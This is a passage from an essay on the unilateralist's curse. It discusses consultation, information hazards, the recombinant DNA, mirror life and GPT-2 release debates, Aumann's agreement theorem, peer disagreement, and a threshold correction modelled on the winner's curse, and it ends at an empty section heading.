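Someone in Joliot's position can often learn what the other parties intend by asking them. Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning a first line of defence against the unilateralist's curse. Consultation is also the mildest of the four responses, because whoever asks for advice remains free to ignore it.

### What other people can add

Other people may have evidence that the party lacks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also excluded most of the laboratories that could have worked on a remedy. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted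 the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the discoverers had probably overestimated the danger.

The right person to consult sometimes works at the same institution. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could use the same method to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Another group at the same institution then argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. They might have said so beforehand if asked, although results look more predictable afterwards.

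Consulting others may show a party that it is far more hopeful than everyone else, even if nobody has new evidence or spots an error. In the earlier example of five parties and a harmful initiative worth −1, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 57.8 per cent. If each party asks one outside adviser for an estimate, and acts only if the average of that estimate and its own is above zero, the chance falls to 33.6 per cent. With three advisers each, it falls to 10.9 per cent. These figures assume that everyone's errors are independent, so such advice could lower the chance by at most this much.

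### How to ask

A party should first work out who else could act. That includes people who considered the initiative and dropped it, since their reasons are some of the most useful evidence available. If a laboratory asks only the groups already using a technique, it will mostly hear from optimists.

Anyone consulting others should collect each person's judgement separately, before any discussion, because people who speak later tend to copy those who spoke earlier. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) illustrates this with drivers heading to the Glastonbury music festival who reach a junction with vandalised signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the route and is correct two times out of three. If the first two cars turn right, the third driver does best to follow them even if he remembers the way as left, because two memories outweigh one. Everyone behind him does the same. If the first two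 drivers were both wrong, which has a 1 in 9 chance, everyone gets lost. In thick fog, with nobody able to see the car in front, each driver would have relied on his own memory and about two thirds would have arrived.

If nine advisers, each right two times out of three about a yes-or-no question, speak in turn and reason as the drivers do, there is a 1 in 9 chance that all nine will be wrong. If they write their answers down before anyone speaks, the chance is 1 in 19,683. With no other evidence, a unanimous answer is 99.8 per cent likely to be right if the advisers wrote separately, but only 80 per cent likely if they spoke in turn.

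Discussion is still worthwhile after people have given their answers, because it can bring out their reasons. But they may still disagree afterwards, as people did after eight weeks of arguing about AI.

The advisers should include people likely to object. Bostrom thinks scholars are very likely to be biased in favour of their own field, and suggests bringing in outsiders who are less biased. Most people turn first to colleagues who share their interests, so they can easily choose agreeable advisers without meaning to. If an initiative's true value is −1 and twenty people judge it independently, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least two of them will favour it. Someone who keeps asking until he has found two supporters will therefore usually find them, and their support is almost no evidence that the initiative is worthwhile.

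Finally, the party should decide before consulting anyone what answer would stop the initiative. Otherwise it can weigh each objection and then dismiss it. It might decide, for example, to give up if two of five advisers think the initiative would do more harm than good. In the same model, that rule would stop 99.7 per cent of initiatives worth −1, but would also stop 18 per cent of those worth +1.

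Consulting others works best before the project starts. Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting which work is likely to produce dangerous information, since decisions are better made in advance than when a paper is about to appear. Fouchier had already presented his ferret flu results at a conference in Malta when an American advisory board recommended against publishing them. By then he had a finished paper to lose, and a public argument about suppressing it was bound to draw attention to its contents.

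### When asking is itself the hazard

Consultation is much harder if the party cannot tell who else could act, or if it cannot describe the project without creating the danger it fears. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous too, because a capable reader may need only to hear that something is possible. Drawing attention to well-known facts can also do harm, since someone who wants to cause damage has many options and benefits from learning which ones experts fear most. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

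A clumsy attempt at secrecy can have the same effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

How dangerous it is to share a finding depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues point out that an easily made discovery can circulate fairly safely if the only plausible misusers are a few sophisticated actors, such as governments, because they could make it themselves. If many unskilled people might misuse it, the same discovery may be the one step they could not have managed, and the step that is hardest to work out is the most dangerous to share.

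The party also has to decide how many people to tell. If each of them has a 2 per cent chance of letting the secret out, telling three creates a risk of about 6 per cent, and telling twenty creates a risk of 33 per cent. But averaging just four independent judgements removed most of the risk of error in the earlier example. So when the information itself is dangerous, it makes sense to consult only a few well-chosen people.

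A biologist who has found a way to make a virus resistant to vaccines may also be able to consult colleagues without revealing her discovery, by asking whether they would publish such a method if they had one. They could give her their view of the benefits and risks, but they could not check her experiment for mistakes, and a sharp colleague might guess that she has found one. Douglas notes in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* that scientists who think they must either publish or keep silent often have other options, such as publishing part of the work or restricting who receives it. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking the identity of those who get access.

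Consulting only a small, discreet circle tends to leave out the people most likely to object. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power chiefly from access to secrets. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when a few experts say that only they can safely discuss a subject.

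### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned him to object. That summer Berg lectured on his work in Erice, Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people then stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Berg consulted other scientists, found that he could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment. He joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube but did not put the result into bacteria.

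By 1973 other researchers had found easier methods that many more laboratories would soon be able to use. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the scientists met the following February.

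About 150 people came to that meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They disagreed for much of the time, until the lawyers gave a talk on who would be liable for an accident, which seems to have helped them reach agreement. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules.

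Several things made this easier than keeping fission secret. The scientists wanted others to know about the method and worried only about particular uses of it, so they could discuss it all in public. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of their scientists knew one another. The letter asked for a delay, so nobody had to give anything up permanently.

The main criticism of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is that scientists alone made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that it was commendable of them to think about the consequences of their work, but inadequate, because they had imposed and lifted the moratorium by themselves. The organisers of the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to lift it, had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Nobody had asked the people who lived near the laboratories.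 In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on plans for such research at Harvard and halted the riskier experiments for several months. A panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, studied the question and let the research go ahead with some extra safeguards.

The criticism is fair, but it is stronger as a point about people's rights than about the accuracy of the risk estimates. The residents of Cambridge reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, but they had a claim to be asked because an accident would have harmed them. It is also unclear whether outsiders would have improved the estimates, since even the experts had hardly any evidence about how the altered bacteria would behave.

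No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA, and the authorities began to relax the rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the moratorium as a mistake. But the chance to compare estimates of the risk was worth a pause of a few months, given what he and his colleagues knew at the time.

### Mirror life

The recent debate about mirror life began much earlier in the technology's development. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some of these molecules, and a few researchers hoped eventually to build a whole reversed cell. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to "design, construct,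 and safely deploy" such cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. Scientists could make it depend on a substance that exists only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without that substance, and another scientist could remove the safeguard fairly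 easily. Drugs and resistant crops could not protect whole ecosystems.

The group included people who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most of its members at first doubted that the danger was serious. They changed their minds after working through the question with specialists in immunology, ecology and plant biology. This is a strong example of what consultation can achieve, whereas the forecasters who debated AI hardly changed their views. A likely reason for the difference is that the specialists brought new facts to the people who wanted to make the bacteria, while both sides in the AI debate had already heard most of the arguments. The people who wanted to make the bacteria also had fairly little to lose, since Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them and recommend no new restrictions on that work.

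The signatories' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who remained unconvinced would not have signed. But the warning did affect people who might have made mirror cells. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports Kate Adamala as saying that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making them had agreed not to. Her co-author Ruslan Medzhitov told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

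The scientists who warned about mirror-image life invited other experts to find fault with their analysis, and several did. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert and one of Lewis's co-authors, who calls the concerns "very theoretical" and thinks bans on research or funding are premature. It also quotes David Van Valen, who considers most of the concerns "overblown". His company develops mirror-image drugs, so he has a commercial interest, though the scientists who issued the warning do not want to stop work like his.

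Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is probably the most important critic, because his laboratory is among those closest to creating mirror life. He says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, and he opposes a broad moratorium on early research that might have medical benefits. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that he also warns that mirror molecules themselves could be toxic, or so useful that they become pollutants.

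*Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) called for an effort to bridge the divergent views. By then, scientists had met to discuss them in Britain, the United States, France and the Netherlands, and a two-day workshop in Washington followed in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the speakers said there, without claiming that they reached a consensus. The speakers differed on whether mirror cells could survive in nature, and thought much of the evidence needed to judge the threat was missing. Some of it could come from safe experiments, such as exposing animals to agreed-upon mirror molecules and measuring their immune responses.

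According to BBC Science Focus, John Glass, who helped write the warning, says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. It is harder to agree on how far short of it to stop. Zhu is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. One speaker in Washington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Others pointed out that enormous technical obstacles might remain between a ribosome and a living cell. James Smith, who also helped write the warning, asked for clear technical milestones at which everyone would stop and review the evidence. That would settle where to stop before anyone has nearly finished a cell and wants to defend the work.

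The organisers of a consultation can influence its result. The National Academies held the workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of eleven people who co-wrote the warning. Even so, the planners gave most of the first day to the science and its applications, and the published record includes plenty of doubt.

The public warning about mirror life, published with a 299-page technical report, may also have drawn the attention of somebody who wants a weapon. The risk seems worth taking. Its authors estimate that creating mirror life is at least a decade away and would need large investments. Few people could therefore misuse the idea, and by Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, those people are sophisticated enough to have thought of it themselves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, also conclude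 that secrecy is infeasible, because the materials and skills exist all over the world. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises their findings, which include the possibility that some scientists will reject the concerns and go ahead.

Since one such laboratory would be enough, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls on policymakers to start now on laws and treaties, which take a long time. As of the end of July, governments had not yet set out any policy, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). A scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General has also warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report by KZ24. The same report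 says that British government advisers stressed the uncertainty, since reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. The discussions continued at a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly fluent prose. OpenAI released only a small version. It held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), for fear that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers thought the fear was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

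In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the model on his own and would release it on 1 July. He wanted to release it partly because he thought people should learn quickly how easily machines could fake text. His announcement gave others several weeks to object. He talked to OpenAI's staff and to people who worked on AI safety, and about a week later he decided not to release the model.

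The people Leahy consulted did not convince him that GPT-2 was especially dangerous. But he came to think that OpenAI was the first prominent laboratory to try holding back a model for safety, and that if an outsider immediately undid the attempt, other laboratories would see no point in trying when a truly dangerous model came along. He had estimated the effects of the text his model would produce, but had given too little weight to the precedent its release would set. His version also turned out to perform worse than OpenAI's, so releasing it would have mattered less than he had supposed.

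Leahy's decision kept such a model out of the public's hands for less than two months. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing time to train. They argued that plenty of others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model in November, after working with several outside research groups, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

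GPT-2 itself seems to have done very little harm. Its text became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and anyone who wanted to deceive people could write the text themselves or pay someone else to. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same size in a day for $672, and anyone can now download free models that write far better.

The kinds of misuse OpenAI worried about came later, with much more capable systems. Machine-written spam and fake reviews are now common, and OpenAI has reported fraudsters and covert propaganda campaigns using its products. The company broadly predicted how people would misuse such models, but it was wrong about how soon a model would be good enough to matter. Gokaslan and Cohen judged the danger of GPT-2 more accurately, but that doesn't undermine Leahy's reason for waiting, which would have applied even if he had known the model was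 harmless.

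## Correcting one's own judgement for the disagreement

Leahy could ask people about GPT-2 because he had already announced his plan. A party that cannot ask others, or that has asked and still disagrees, can adjust its own estimate to account for the disagreement. How far it should adjust depends on why they disagree. The others may have evidence the party lacks, someone may have reasoned badly, or the two sides may have started from different priors.

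### Why ideal reasoners would agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a prior and then receive different private evidence about a claim. He proved that if their new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Two people meet this condition if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

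One of Aumann's examples, adapted to cards, shows why the condition matters. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4 and equally likely, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose the card is the 1. Ann knows it is the 1 or the 2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Ben knows only that it is not the 4, so he gives it 1/3.

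Each can already work out the other's figure. Ben knows that Ann would say 1/2 whatever the card was, and Ann knows that Ben must say 1/3 because the card is low. They still disagree, because Ben cannot tell whether Ann knows his figure. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3. In that case Ann could not rule out the 4, which would have made Ben certain of the claim.

They now take turns stating their probabilities. Ann says 1/2, from which Ben learns nothing. Ben says 1/3, so Ann learns that the card is not the 4. Ann says 1/2 again. If the card were the 3, she would have worked that out from Ben's answer and said 0, so Ben concludes that the card is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2. They now agree without having shared any other information.

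The proof starts with all the situations that are compatible with what the two people commonly know. Ann's evidence sorts these situations into groups, and in every group her probability for the claim is the same number, q₁, so the claim also has probability q₁ across all the groups together. Ben's evidence sorts the same situations into different groups, and the same argument gives q₂. Since both people started from the same prior and are looking at the same set of situations, q₁ = q₂.

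The result does not mean that people should average their estimates. In another of Aumann's examples, two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If both had got heads, they would have started at 2/3 and moved up to 3/4 after the exchange, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.

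The inference is harder when neither person knows how much evidence the other has, because someone who has seen three heads in four tosses also says 2/3. Each may then trust his own tosses more, and they may need several exchanges before their estimates agree.

People who exchange only their estimates may also agree on a poor one. Suppose two coins are tossed, two people each see a different coin, and both estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2 and agree at once, although together they have enough information to be certain. Two laboratories that exchanged only their estimates of a danger could likewise agree that it was modest, even though anyone who had seen both sets of data would be alarmed. This is a good reason to share evidence as well as conclusions whenever it is safe.

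Later work has made the theorem less remote from real conversations. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two ideal reasoners need on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 90 per cent chance of coming within ten percentage points, that is about a thousand messages, give or take a constant factor. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that even when common knowledge holds only approximately, there is a limit on how far apart the two probabilities can be.

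Other assumptions are harder to relax. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof uses several assumptions that he leaves out of the theorem's statement. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates it in the standard way. Two scientists who suspect each other of bias do not meet this condition, even if both are unbiased.

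### Self-deception or different priors

If ideal reasoners with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree, then people who knowingly disagree must have different priors or fall short of the ideal. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue that most of them fall short and hide this from themselves.

Their evidence starts with how real conversations go. Suppose John says that a car is six years old and Mary, having heard him, says three. If both were using all the information they had, Mary could not predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below her own. In practice she can safely predict that it will be above three, because he will move towards her only a little, if at all. The forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing about AI behaved in much the same way, and either group could have predicted whether the other's next forecasts would be above or below its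 own.

Cowen and Hanson argue that people continue to disagree because most have a prior that favours themselves. They assume from the outset, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey Cowen and Hanson cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. Chance influences, such as mood or the way somebody first heard about a subject, give people different opinions, and their belief that their own judgement is better then stops them from correcting for the difference.

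People readily criticise this habit in others, such as a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who trusts his own view over that of better-qualified staff. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it exists mainly because the parties break standards of reasoning that they apply to everyone else. This is a stricter sense of the word than the one used so far. Two scientists could be well informed, sincere and devoted to the common good, and still be dishonest in this sense because each discounts the other's view only because the other is someone else.

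Surveys show that people overrate themselves, but not how much disagreement this causes. Cowen and Hanson try to estimate how many people are free of this fault. If one person in ten thousand were, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of such people should have met and stopped disagreeing dishonestly. They know of no such pair, but nobody records which pairs have stopped arguing, and a thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss. Their smaller calculation, which predicts ten such pairs among two million academics, has the same problem.

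The more basic reply is that priors may reasonably differ. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their priors, when the standard theory of choice derives both tastes and probabilities separately for each person. If priors are personal, two people can know everything about each other's opinions, make no mistakes and still never agree. Even then, not every pattern of opinion would be reasonable. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that anything can happen without a common prior, and looks for results that still hold.

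Aumann thought his theorem might be evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily about probabilities. He did not find this conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic errors. Cowen and Hanson do not claim to settle whether different priors are rational, so they ask instead whether disagreements are honest.

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) considers whether different priors can justify a disagreement. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and both attribute this to their priors. Those priors came from somewhere, perhaps genes or upbringing. Hanson asks each astronomer to imagine not yet knowing which prior he would get. If he is consistent, his actual prior should match what he would then believe on learning how the priors had been assigned.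 If he also thinks the priors were equally likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, the two priors must be the same. To keep disagreeing, each astronomer therefore has to believe that the process that formed his prior tracked the truth better than the one that formed his colleague's. Nothing known about genetics supports that belief. For example, a woman who inherits a tendency to optimism did not inherit it because optimism was more accurate in her case than in her brother's.

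Hanson's argument is a good test of one's own confidence. A virologist who thinks an experiment is safe can ask whether she would still think so if she had trained with its critics, and if not, whether she has any reason to believe her own training was more reliable. Sometimes she will have one. In the debate about AI, the sceptical forecasters could point to their record of accurate predictions and the specialists to their knowledge of the field, and the argument allows such evidence. But it shows only that people who agree about the origins of their priors should share a prior, not which prior that should be. Two people could accept every step and still have no way to choose between 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent.

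### What a peer's disagreement is worth

Philosophers have approached the same problem without assuming ideal reasoners. They ask what someone should do after learning that an epistemic peer disagrees. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself and about as good at judging the question.

Justin (2025) gives a simple case in *More Hope for Conciliationism*. You and Rory are copy-editors with equally good records. You both correct the same article under a strict style guide, and you find 76 mistakes while Rory finds 70. You both check your work and get the same totals again. At least one of you is wrong, and nothing suggests that it is Rory rather than you, so it seems reasonable to become much less sure that 76 is right. Conciliationism is the general view that peers should move towards each other in this way, and Adam Elga and David Christensen are among its main defenders.

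Elga argues that the alternative is absurd because it would let you conclude that you are a better editor than Rory without anyone checking an answer. Suppose that whenever you and Rory disagree, you may be 70 per cent confident that you are right. If exactly one of you is right each time, then after 100 disagreements you should be more than 99.99 per cent confident that you have been right more often than she has.

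Christensen adds a rule, called independence, that a reason to discount a peer's opinion must not come from the reasoning the peer disputes. You cannot argue that Rory must have been careless because there are 76 mistakes and she found only 70, but you could point out that she was tired. Christensen compares peers to thermometers. If two thermometers have been equally accurate and now differ, you have no reason to believe one just because you are holding it.

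Thomas Kelly objects that giving peers equal weight throws away the original evidence. Suppose a set of data supports a risk of 20 per cent. One scientist reads it correctly, while her peer misreads it and says 80. If they give each other equal weight, both end up near 50. They would also end up there if the data supported 80 per cent and she had misread them, so their answer doesn't depend on what the data support. Kelly thinks a reasonable person weighs the data and the disagreement together, so whoever judged the data correctly has less reason to change their estimate.

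A defender of conciliation can reply that neither scientist knows which of them has misread the data, and that the one who is wrong will feel as sure as the one who is right. Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, agree with Christensen that Kelly's view needs something like the independence rule. Without it, anyone who believed the data settled the question could never have reason to change their mind, however many peers disagreed.

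The dispute over ferret flu gives Kelly some support. An outsider who took the midpoint between Fouchier's estimate and his critics' would have learned nothing from the argument about undetected infections. When the reasons are available and one side's reasoning contains a clear error, it is better to find the error than to average the conclusions. Elga and Christensen's advice is more useful for the uncertainty that remains after both sides have given their reasons.

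Kelly also gives a case where independence seems to go too far, which Justin retells using the Black Death. A colleague whom Rory considers her equal in historical knowledge tells her that the Black Death never happened. Surely she need not start to doubt that it did. Yet her best reason for dismissing him is her evidence that it happened, and independence appears to forbid her from using that evidence. Christensen answers that a claim this extreme is more likely to be a joke or the result of a lost bet than an honest mistake. Justin prefers to narrow the rule, so that a disagreement rules out only the reasoning it casts doubt on.

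Conciliationists find one objection particularly awkward. Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so a consistent conciliationist should lose confidence in it. One critic has written an obituary for the view, and another says there is no hope for it. Justin is more optimistic. He says it is unsettled whether evidence about one's own reliability should change one's opinion of the matter at hand, but that if it should, conciliationism probably follows.

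That condition seems easy to accept when a mistake would harm other people. A surgeon who learned that somebody might have given her a drug that impairs reasoning would not go ahead with an operation just because her plan still looked sound to her. Chaturvedi and Kashyap use the drug comparison to argue that a peer's dissent is evidence about one's own fallibility, and they reject the suggestion that it has force only because peers owe one another an answer. They conclude that dissent can count even if the peer is absent. This matters a great deal in a unilateralist situation, where the person considering an initiative may not know who decided against it.

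### Modesty as a general policy

Outside academic philosophy, people argue about how far to trust their own judgement against that of experts. Gregory Lewis, who asked whether the horsepox paper was a case of the unilateralist's curse, defended a strong form of modesty in a 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He distinguishes between what a person would conclude from the arguments alone and what they should believe all things considered. For the second judgement, he argues, they should give their own conclusion no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge, and less than that of anyone better placed.

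Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He thinks experts often work in institutions that do not reward them for getting the right answer, and that an outsider can sometimes see this and do better. He believed, for example, that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, at enormous cost to the country, and that its officials had little to gain personally from changing it. He also describes treating his wife's winter depression with far more light after the usual lamps had failed. He thinks people who defer by habit never find out how good their own judgement is.

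Both are partly right, and the light bulbs suggest where to draw the line. If Yudkowsky's idea had failed, he would have wasted some money, but he would have known within weeks and could have taken the bulbs down. Someone who publishes a method for making a virus more dangerous may not learn of the mistake for years and cannot take it back. Modesty about one's own judgement therefore matters little for experiments like Yudkowsky's but a good deal for acts like publishing that method.

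Yudkowsky's argument is also useful in unilateralist situations, because applying it means considering why the others have held back. If officials are silent about a misleading case for war because dissent would end their careers, their silence is weak evidence about whether a leak would do good. It would be stronger evidence if they had nothing to lose by speaking out.

Lewis's distinction also lets modest people remain useful as independent advisers. They can report their own assessment of the arguments while acting on the estimate they have corrected for disagreement.

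### A correction that needs no conversation

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a sufficiently rational party can also correct for the curse without learning what the others think, as a careful bidder does at an auction.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) explains the bidder's problem with a game in which Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only how much is in their own wallet. An auctioneer sells the two wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the lower bid. Alice has $30 and expects Bob's wallet to hold $50, the average, so she bids $80. If Bob reasons in the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30, and in those cases he has $15 on average. She then pays an average of $65, Bob's bid, for wallets containing an average of $45, and so loses $20 on average. Her estimate of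 Bob's wallet was reasonable before the auction, but far too high for the cases in which she wins.

Alice should have asked what the wallets would be worth if she won. If both players bid twice what they have, Alice, who has $30, bids $60. When she wins, she pays an average of $30 for wallets worth an average of $45.

A party considering an initiative should likewise ask what it would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. It should ask this even if it doesn't know what the others decided, because its own choice matters only if they all decided against it.

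Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model. Each party receives a reading of the initiative's value, equal to the true value plus a standard normal error, as in the earlier calculations. True values follow a standard normal distribution around zero, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. Each party acts only if its reading is above a shared threshold T. The best threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four.

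For two parties the figure follows from one condition. A party whose reading is exactly T should be indifferent between acting and holding back, given that the other party's reading is below T:

E(V | s₁ = T, s₂ < T) = 0

V is the true value, and s₁ and s₂ are the two readings. Before anyone has a reading, the best guess of V is zero, and this guess is as precise as one reading. Someone who saw both readings would therefore estimate V as the average of the three numbers, (0 + s₁ + s₂)/3. If s₁ = T, this estimate is zero on average only if the other reading averages −T in the cases where it lies below T.

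The next step is to find that average. A party that knows only its own reading of T expects V to be T/2, with a variance of 1/2. The other reading adds an error with a variance of 1, so it has a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation σ = √1.5, or about 1.225. If we count only the cases below T, its average is

T/2 − σφ(z)/Φ(z), where z = T/(2σ)

In this formula φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Setting the average equal to −T gives 3T/2 = σφ(z)/Φ(z). Since T = 2σz, this simplifies to

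3z = φ(z)/Φ(z)

The solution is z ≈ 0.221, where φ is 0.389 and Φ is 0.587. Their ratio is 0.663, which is three times 0.221. The threshold is therefore T = 2 × 1.225 × 0.221 ≈ 0.54.

A party with a reading of 0.54 that ignored the other party would estimate the initiative's value at 0.27 and go ahead. The other party's silence is evidence that the initiative is worse, and taking it into account lowers the estimate to zero. With four parties, each has to allow for the silence of three others, so the threshold rises to 1.

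| Number of parties and rule | Chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an initiative worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each acts above 0 | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| Two, each acts above 0.54 | 12.0% | 89.6% |
| Four, each acts above 0 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Four, each acts above 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |

With four parties, the correction cuts the risk from a harmful initiative of this size by more than four fifths and loses about 6 per cent of the good ones. The same reasoning applies to a veto, with the signs reversed. When either of two parties can block an initiative, each should do so only if its reading is below −0.54, because its veto changes the outcome only when the other party approves.

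### What the threshold depends on

The numbers 0.54 and 1 depend first on how good initiatives of that kind usually are, so a laboratory could not write them into its rules as constants. If the average value is +1 instead of zero, the same condition gives a threshold of about −0.1 for two parties, so a party could go ahead even on a slightly unfavourable reading. If the average is −1, the threshold is about 1.26. Two people with different priors about a technology will therefore correct for the curse by different amounts, and the optimist will again be more likely to act.

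The best threshold also depends on how the others decide, and it is higher when they are less careful. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone uses the best threshold and knows that the others do. Suppose instead that one of two parties acts on any reading above zero. If it doesn't act, its reading was below zero, which is stronger evidence against acting than a reading below 0.54. The other party should therefore raise its own threshold to about 0.84.

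A party must also have some idea of how many others could have acted, and as the example of the twenty laboratories showed, it is easy to count only those that acquired the means. The others' inaction is a warning only if they considered acting and decided against it, and in the case of horsepox it was uncertain whether they had.

A party should not correct twice for the same people's views. If it has already learned what the others think and adjusted its estimate, it learns nothing more from their silence, and also raising its threshold for acting would make it too cautious.

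Few people will solve such equations before they publish a paper. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the full method is usually feasible, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of an initiative can seldom be expressed as a single number. In a rougher version that needs no mathematics, the party supposes that every other competent group has considered the same initiative and rejected it, then asks whether it would still want to go ahead. A researcher may have a good reason to proceed, such as evidence that the others could not have had. If she only has a favourable impression of the same facts, she should probably stop.

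### Whether people make the correction

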